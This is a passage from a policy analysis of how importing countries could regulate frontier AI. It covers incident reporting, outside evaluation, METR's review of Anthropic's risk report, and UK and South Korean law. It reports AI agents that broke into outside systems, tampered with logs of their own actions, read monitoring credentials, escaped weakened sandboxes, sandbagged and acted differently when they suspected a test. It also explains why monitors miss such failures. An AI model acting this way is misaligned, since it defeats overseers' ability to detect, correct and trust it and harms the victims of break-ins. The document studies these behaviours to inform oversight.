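By October, the Commission's AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office had judged the documents insufficient. The first round of requests to developers of the most advanced models had included a question about whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

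On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, explained the reasons to journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The Commission regulates the largest importing market, and three months after gaining its enforcement powers it was still asking how many incidents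 had happened there.

Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### What developers miss, and why they may report little

OpenAI and Anthropic learned of these break-ins late, even though they have some of the best security staff in the industry. Even in the Hugging Face case, which came closest to timely detection, the decisive alert came six days after the attack ended and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.

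Küsters argues that reading a model's chain of thought, which developers had hoped would catch this kind of behaviour, works far better after the event than during it. Some of OpenAI's agents apparently acknowledged in writing that they were doing something illegitimate, but nobody can read the output of millions of runs, and automatic monitors produce too many false alarms.

In Anthropic's figures, six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six but also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs would raise about 1,416 alerts, of which 1,410 would be false. Staff who had checked the first few hundred and found nothing might well stop looking carefully.

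Developers also have reasons to say little about what they do find, because a report can lead to an investigation, a lawsuit and bad publicity. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A $1 million penalty for staying silent is small by comparison. If the reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, the developer also has a reason not to look hard for one.

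The companies behaved better in 2026 than these incentives would suggest. Anthropic reviewed its old test runs and disclosed break-ins that two of the victims had not known about. OpenAI published a 37-page report and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, which METR praised as an excellent precedent. But OpenAI set the scope of the outside review and limited it to 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings of May and June. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report also omitted the instructions the company had given the agents. A less willing company could have disclosed much less without breaking California's law.

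### Whether the proposed remedies would have helped

California is considering a wider definition of reportable incidents. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The recommendations followed on 18 November but have not yet become law. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists wider incident reporting among them, along with independent testing and state power to order an emergency shutdown.

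A wider definition would close the clearest gap by covering the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's break-ins, even though nobody was hurt. It would also bring in many more reports, and an office that receives hundreds of notices about agents behaving oddly needs people who can tell which ones matter. The Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, by Singer and colleagues, lists how incident information is sorted among the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

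The Carnegie study describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The checking is weak for incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the events of 2026 support its point, because outsiders revealed both of the September cases. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California will need to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

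#### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can help only if someone inside the company knows about the problem. People at OpenAI knew of a problem from late May, when an internal team saw an agent on the internet, and again in the weeks before the company confirmed the Graz incident.

SB 53 protects all employees who report a violation of the law. It protects employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. An OpenAI engineer in May would have had trouble using either protection to report the unauthorised internet access. It probably wasn't a reportable incident, so keeping quiet about it broke no rule, and few people would have called it a risk of 50 deaths.

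Many people who might know about an incident aren't employees. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, and late amendments to the bill limited who could claim protection. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that legislators removed protection for outside testing organisations at the last minute, so a developer can silence them with a non-disclosure agreement. This gap matters for cases like Anthropic's, where the break-ins involved the test environment of an outside firm, Irregular, whose staff were well placed to notice a problem. New York's law has no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS.

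Importing countries also can't count on American whistleblowers being protected when they report abroad. SB 53 protects people who report within the company, to California's attorney general or to a federal authority. It doesn't protect an engineer in San Francisco who contacts a regulator in London or Seoul. The EU's whistleblower channel can receive such a report, but it can't stop an American employer from dismissing the person who sent it.

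#### Logs

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. In 2026, Anthropic could find six bad runs among 141,006 only because it had kept such records, and METR and Redwood used transcripts to work out why agents had joined the attack.

Publishing full records would be risky because they may contain passwords, private data and working attack methods. A developer could instead keep them for a fixed period and give them to a regulator on request, which would provide most of the benefit. It would also need to store them where its agents can't reach them. METR and Redwood describe a large project among OpenAI's agents to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The Next Web reports that agents inside OpenAI also read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the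 monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

A developer can have logs of an incident and still not report it. OpenAI presumably had records of the Graz posts for months, but nobody there acted on them until late summer. A logging rule mostly helps a regulator that already suspects something and wants to check the developer's account.

#### Victims and outside researchers

Reports from victims are useful because they don't depend on the developer. Hugging Face went public three days after the attack ended, before OpenAI knew it was involved. The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found stolen login details that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

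An authority that received reports from both sides could make such matches routinely. It would still miss many, because most organisations are less alert than Hugging Face. Two of Anthropic's three victims noticed nothing, and a dormant wiki may have no one watching it. So the authority would also need to accept reports from independent researchers.

Even a victim that notices an attack may blame an ordinary criminal and report it to the police or a cybersecurity agency. An importing country would have to make sure these reports also reach the people who supervise AI developers. Küsters notes that independent investigators examine aviation accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones, and asks whether the AI Office could do something similar.

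#### Other governments

No US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News, so Washington may have no report to give a foreign government that asks for one. California's reports go to a state agency, and other countries will see an anonymised annual summary. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk.

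Even without an agreement, an importing country could make access conditional on the developer sending it a same-day copy of any incident report the developer files with another government. This would take the developer almost no effort, and a small country would learn of an incident as early as officials in Brussels do. The requirement would have helped with the Graz wiki incident, which OpenAI reported in Brussels. Between May and September, it would not have alerted the country to the RubyGems attack unless OpenAI had reported that attack to another government.

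## Evaluations and controllability evidence: METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

To decide whether a model should enter the market, a regulator needs evidence of what the model can do and how it is likely to behave. Incident reports come too late for this decision, and most of the available evidence comes from the developer's own tests. In 2026, METR, an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's evidence and published its opinion of it.

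Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misaligned models are those that pursue aims their developer did not intend.

METR, one of the two groups that analysed the Hugging Face attack, reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A regulator that had asked the reviewers only whether the rating was right would have been told yes, and might not have learned of this shortcoming.

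### What test results can prove

Test results can support four different claims about a model: that it lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards hold, that it doesn't act against the people who operate it, and that those people can monitor and stop it. Companies tend to publish the evidence for all four together, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

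To show that a model lacks an ability, testers switch off its safeguards, give it good tools and set it hard tasks, such as the stages of a cyberattack. If it still fails, it probably couldn't do the damage even if a user wanted it to. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. But it applies only to the model tested, and the tests become less informative as models improve. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's models had "saturated" its best task-based tests of automated AI research by August 2026, scoring so well that the tests could no longer reveal a limit.

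A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic treats this as possible in tests of dangerous abilities. A person could instruct the model to underperform, or the model could do so unprompted, for instance because a weaker score would make its release more likely.

Many safeguards are separate from the model. A classifier, for example, is a program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Testers attack it and count how often they get through, but a regulator can't learn anything from that count about places where the classifier isn't running. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap at the time, and laboratory tests of the classifiers could have gone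 perfectly throughout.

Testers check whether a model acts against its operators by giving it a task where breaking a rule would help it finish, and recording what it does. The results are evidence of how the model behaves under test, and they count for less if it behaves differently elsewhere.

Monitoring needs its own tests, and testers can run them by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones and measuring how many the monitors catch and how quickly. Anthropic distinguishes monitoring that reviews a model's actions afterwards from controls that block them, such as closed test environments and human review of code changes. Reviewing actions afterwards is too late if they can't be reversed. Controllability evidence has to cover both the model's behaviour and the monitoring, because a well-behaved model may still fail occasionally and a monitor may miss the failure.

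Anthropic's report describes monitoring in detail only for use inside the company. Anthropic considers customers' use less likely than internal use to cause catastrophic harm, but rates harm from customers' use as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. An importing country would therefore have to ask separately who monitors the model when a local bank or hospital runs it.

Most of this evidence is of little use for open-weight models, because users can alter them and run them unmonitored. Evidence that a model lacks an ability is still useful, although further training could give the model that ability.

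### From evidence to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about risk. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long required safety cases. The operator states its main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together support it, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step instead of arguing about whether the whole system seems safe.

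Anthropic's reports come close to this. An early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk from the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Bowman and colleagues presented it as an account of how much risk there was, not as a safety case. A regulator deciding on access also needs a limit to compare the risk with, and the EU's AI Act leaves each developer to choose that limit.

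In the August report, Anthropic supported its rating with eight claims:

1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that it already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is low.
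5. Its protections would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They would be "somewhat likely" to prevent one from general misalignment that it doesn't know about.
7. It has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Setting out the argument like this makes its weaker steps easier to find. The third claim, for example, rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Two of these support only the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", yet Anthropic concludes overall that it is "very unlikely".

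Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time, but if they miss it for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, both will miss it 20% of the time. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could affect both its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones.

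### Why METR agreed with the rating but not the argument

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without testing any models or examining the company's logs themselves. But that version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

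METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Of the eight claims, METR relied mostly on something like the first, and much less on those about hidden misalignment and protection against it.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. For a regulator, this is the most damaging finding in the review, because a "low" rating is weak evidence about a model's risk if the same methods would have given a more dangerous model that rating too.

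METR's criticisms matter even though it agreed with the conclusion, because its agreement depended on the limited capabilities of the models of July 2026, which may not stay limited for long. Anthropic warns that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If the case for access depends on limited capability, the regulator has to review it with each substantially stronger model.

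METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development (METR, 2026). It agreed, but it relied on evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

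The next review of that subject, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was less reassuring. METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer and an outside reviewer can therefore agree on the level of risk but disagree about whether it is time to act.

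### What the tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 found

METR's October review covered the situation in July, so it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November. Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. Part of the evidence came from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The testers recorded how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results as 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

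The fall from 39% is large enough to be convincing even if the test had only 100 scenarios. But with 1,000 scenarios per model, the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would be 31 failures against 33, which could easily be chance. Testers would need roughly 60,000 scenarios per model for a difference that small to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A regulator that receives only percentages can't tell whether a difference could easily be chance.

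Mythos 5, at 39%, was also one of the two main models covered by the August report. Its result fits METR's view that the case for low risk did not rest on alignment training. But these percentages do not predict everyday behaviour, because the testers deliberately weakened the sandbox and most users' tasks offer no comparable opportunity.

The low figure for Mythos 5.2 might also be too low. The model voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

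This is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. A model that suspects a test isn't necessarily sure of it and may still behave as it otherwise would, but testers can't assume that it will. Their results may only show how the model behaves when it suspects a test. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, according to Kumari, but the company acknowledges that its ways of measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than it can detect.

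### How much a clean record proves

Even without evaluation awareness, a clean test record proves less than it seems to. Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

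(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, the tests can't rule out up to about 3,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million uses |
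|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Serious failures can be too rare for 1,000 trials to detect reliably. If a model fails as often as Anthropic's did in the cybersecurity tests that led to break-ins, six times in 141,006 runs, 1,000 trials will miss the problem more than 95% of the time.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that trials are independent and that testers notice every failure, and both assumptions are hard to satisfy. If testers run 1,000 slight variations on one scenario, the trials aren't independent and may be worth little more than a few. AISI treats its counts of cheating by models as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, 1,000 apparently clean trials count as about 500, and the limit doubles to 0.6%.

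Above all, the trials have to resemble real use, and they may not, even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that single-question tests miss harm that emerges gradually over a conversation. A model may handle the first message well but respond badly by the fifth.

Evaluation awareness undermines the calculation more seriously. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 trials and behaves better whenever it does. Only the other 40 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If none of those 40 is a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/40, or about 7.5%, which would allow 75,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. This example assumes the worst about how the model responds to suspicion, but it also assumes that the model suspected nothing in the 40 trials, when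 it might have recognised some of those tests without any visible sign.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this, because even a million trials that the model recognises as tests give a precise measure only of its behaviour in tests. Knowing how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work for customers would help more. If that rate is also about 96%, the tests may represent real use quite well, but if it is 2%, they probably don't. A regulator should ask for both figures, although a developer could estimate the second only by analysing its customers' conversations, which raises privacy questions.

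### Who checks, who pays and who may publish

#### Access

METR had access to more information in some of its other work than it did for the October review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials. METR also ran a pilot assessment of how AI agents might escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that wider and deeper access had allowed it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats in its earlier work. It also found periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. Companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, so an assessment tied to release may come too late.

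Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before METR's October review, announced that a METR team would get much more access than before, similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk team.

Outside review can be useful even before the reviewers start reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a set that their search for break-ins had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

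#### Money and personal ties

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the first condition, but it is less clear whether it meets the second, since a group that studies frontier models can't do much without access to them.

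Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

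METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that personal ties have not silenced it. A regulator could further reduce the influence of such ties by using several evaluators and requiring them to disclose their connections. The point about authority is harder to answer, because evaluators can't resolve it through good conduct. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. An importing country could require developers to give evaluators continued access as a condition of selling the model there. The EU already has the formal power to compel access for experts it chooses.

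#### Publication

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But as long as a developer holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews the developer allows and can't tell whether there were others. The terms for the embedded team are better, because Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

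A developer can remove evidence from a published review even without a veto. From mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff saw internal test scores, staff surveys and training compute figures, and conducted about 15 interviews, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

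Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a fair reason for keeping it from the public, but a weaker one for keeping it from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. thezvi suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report. A foreign government can't do that, but it can refuse Anthropic access to its market until its officials have read the unredacted version. Developers would reasonably want strict limits on who could see it, because a leak from any of 20 governments would reach their competitors.

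### Checking that the model on sale is the model tested

All of this evidence concerns a particular version of a model. A customer who uses a model through an API sees only its replies, so they can't tell whether the developer has changed it since it was evaluated or a reseller has substituted a cheaper model.

The check is simple for open-weight models, because an evaluator can compute a digital fingerprint of the files it tested and anyone can compare it with the fingerprint of the files on offer. For models whose weights are secret, Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators have built a prototype called FlashProve. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights in advance and attaches a mathematical proof to each reply. A customer or regulator can then confirm that the reply came from the model with that fingerprint, without seeing the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un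 sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests, among other uses, supporting regulators that require companies to serve only approved models.

Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Producing one takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally, but a provider wouldn't have to prove every reply. If a regulator demanded proofs for one in every 10,000 replies, chosen after the replies were given, this would add less than 1% to the provider's computing.

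The prototype has more serious limits than its cost. It handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, about a page or two of text, and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token. It also proves the output of a special version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always chooses the most likely next token. Commercial services usually work differently. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that when researchers compared 192 replies from a conventionally run model with those from the special version, none matched at every position. Anthropic has not announced plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services.

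A proof about the weights would also not cover the classifiers and monitors around the model, so it would still pass if a developer served the approved model with those safeguards switched off.

### What a regulator could require now

An importing country could already demand a lot from developers without a large laboratory of its own. The simplest requirement is the developer's unredacted risk report, written as a safety case with a stated limit on acceptable risk. METR's three reviewers learned something important about Anthropic's monitoring just by reading the fuller version. The regulator could also have an outside evaluator state in writing whether the evidence supports the risk rating and whether the developer's methods would have detected a higher risk.

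Test results should come with the number of trials and failures, the share of planted failures that the monitors caught, and the share of trials in which the model suspected it was being tested. Ryan notes that Anthropic recommends that developers report statistical uncertainty and document how they ran their tests, so this shouldn't be a heavy burden.

The regulator could also ask the developer to demonstrate that it can stop the model. For a model that runs on the developer's machines, officials could open test accounts, order the developer without warning to suspend them, and time how long it takes. The drill could include accounts with cloud companies and resellers, where the developer has less direct control. A successful drill would prove that the developer can cut off users in that country, but not that it would notice when it needed to.

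To deal with changes after approval, the developer could file a fingerprint of each version it has tested and report any new version before offering it. Officials couldn't yet confirm from a secret model's replies that it matched its fingerprint, so they would depend on inspections, whistleblowers and fines for false statements. They could also ask the model the same questions every week and look for sudden changes in its replies. This might reveal a substitution but would probably miss a subtle one.

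AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, treats testing before release as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring in use and investigation after incidents. An importing country would need all three, because no current test can verify that a model has no hidden misalignment, or that it behaves as well when it detects no signs of testing as it does in an evaluation. A regulator that required proof of either would have to refuse every frontier model or accept evidence that falls short of proof.

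The regulator could instead make access depend more heavily on what the model can do. Officials or their chosen evaluators can test abilities through an API, ideally on a version with few safeguards, without taking the developer's word for the result. A model with limited abilities could enter the market on fairly light conditions. As its successors became more capable, the regulator could restrict them to vetted users or to tasks where a failure would do little damage, until better evidence about their behaviour existed. Sandbagging could still spoil the ability tests, so the regulator would also need to compare the results with what customers do with the model once it is on sale.

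## Minimum conditions in two importing countries: the United Kingdom and South Korea

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test frontier models, but no British law requires developers to cooperate. South Korea has passed a law with safety duties for the most powerful models, including foreign ones, but those duties are light and the penalties are small.

### Why British MPs want more than voluntary testing

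AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists. In a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister described it as one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with every frontier company before they released their models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that its scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

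AISI has no formal authority over the companies, as officials admitted to the Commons business committee on 13 October. Its director, Henry de Zoete, said AISI does not certify models and could not stop a company from releasing one that AISI considered dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, AISI's parent department, agreed that the whole regime was voluntary for now, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

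At the same hearing, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not refuse enough requests and its alignment had not progressed enough. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that he called this evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It may well be, but OpenAI applied its own standard in deciding. MPs heard that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

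MPs also asked what the companies would do if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned them about a model. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. OpenAI would halt training or release if it controlled the model, but Duff Gordon pointed out that other companies sometimes host its models (TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*). Anthropic would therefore judge the evidence against its own product, and OpenAI's promise doesn't cover copies it doesn't control.

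The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Separating the regulator from AISI has a practical advantage, because engineers may speak less freely to testers who can punish their employer.

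The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The table, based on the account by the Society for Computers & Law, pairs each gap with the relevant recommendations.

| Gap | What the committee recommends |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of unacceptable harms or risk limits | Ministers set the limits, and the public can see the evidence for them and how to challenge them |
| 2. No legal power to access models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
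| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Developers substantiate their claims, and the regulator can require outside verification |
| 4. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Safeguards apply during development, and the regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| 5. No required safety evidence before release | Independent experts scrutinise a mandatory assessment, and material changes trigger a new one |
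| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Developers report incidents, including near misses |
| 7. No power to stop a model | The regulator can delay or prohibit release and suspend services |
| 8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | The regulator can prohibit release, and ministers seek international cooperation on high-risk releases |
| 9. Weak liability and redress | The law clarifies who is responsible along the supply chain, gives people routes to redress and criminalises harmful misuse |
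| 10. Poor protection for whistleblowers | Staff get protected channels for raising concerns |

Other parliamentarians had already pressed for legislation. In January, a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action. The committee's members want a single statutory oversight body that can impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

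### The ministers' case for keeping cooperation voluntary

The government does not appear to have published a formal response to *Guardrails for growth* by early December. In a ministerial letter to the committee in September, Narayan (2026) had said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), an October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but put more weight on the state's expertise. Narayan argued that early laws to protect children in British mills achieved little because nobody could enforce them until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison supports the committee's position at least as well as the government's, because the inspectors had laws to enforce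 and AISI has none.

Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, made a different argument on the BBC in early December. The head of MI6 had just suggested that AI developers must allow independent testing. Reynolds was asked whether the law could force them to, and he replied that Britain might then lose access to frontier models. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports his view that having rules but "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having the companies and no rules. He also doubted that one country could legislate for technology developed mainly in the United States and China.

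The fear of losing access has some basis. In July, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, said that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks (transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so not having one hadn't protected its access. AISI's early access to new models isn't secure either. Narayan told Parliament that keeping it had involved weeks of work with the developers and the US government.

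The developers disagree about legislation. At the October hearing, Anthropic called for mandatory rules, and OpenAI wanted some, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind preferred to talk about standards, and Meta praised Britain's existing sector regulators, as Infobae reports. A company that has asked MPs for binding rules would find it awkward to leave Britain over such rules, though it might still object to particular ones.

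As a narrower change, ministers are considering strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations identify and report near misses involving AI. The bill is before the House of Lords and covers essential services such as health and drinking water. If the duty falls on the operators of those services, it will reveal little about what happens inside AI developers' laboratories. With developers, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has relied on requests. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes how he asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, while seeking an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency.

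### What South Korea's law requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), it made South Korea the first country to set safety requirements for "high-performance" AI. The EU's duties, however, had begun five months earlier. The Act also sets transparency rules for generative AI and duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, and therefore subject to both sets of duties.

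The safety duties for high-performance AI in Article 32 apply to systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its top class. The full set of EU duties would therefore apply to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the Article 32 duties would not. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists two further criteria besides compute: the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. These seem to narrow the class, whereas the EU can use its other criteria to include a capable model below its threshold.

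A company with a covered system has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the company may also need a risk management plan and measures to protect users, and must report the outcomes to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry's draft safety notice also covered incident management, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. None of these duties requires the company to get the ministry's approval before a launch.

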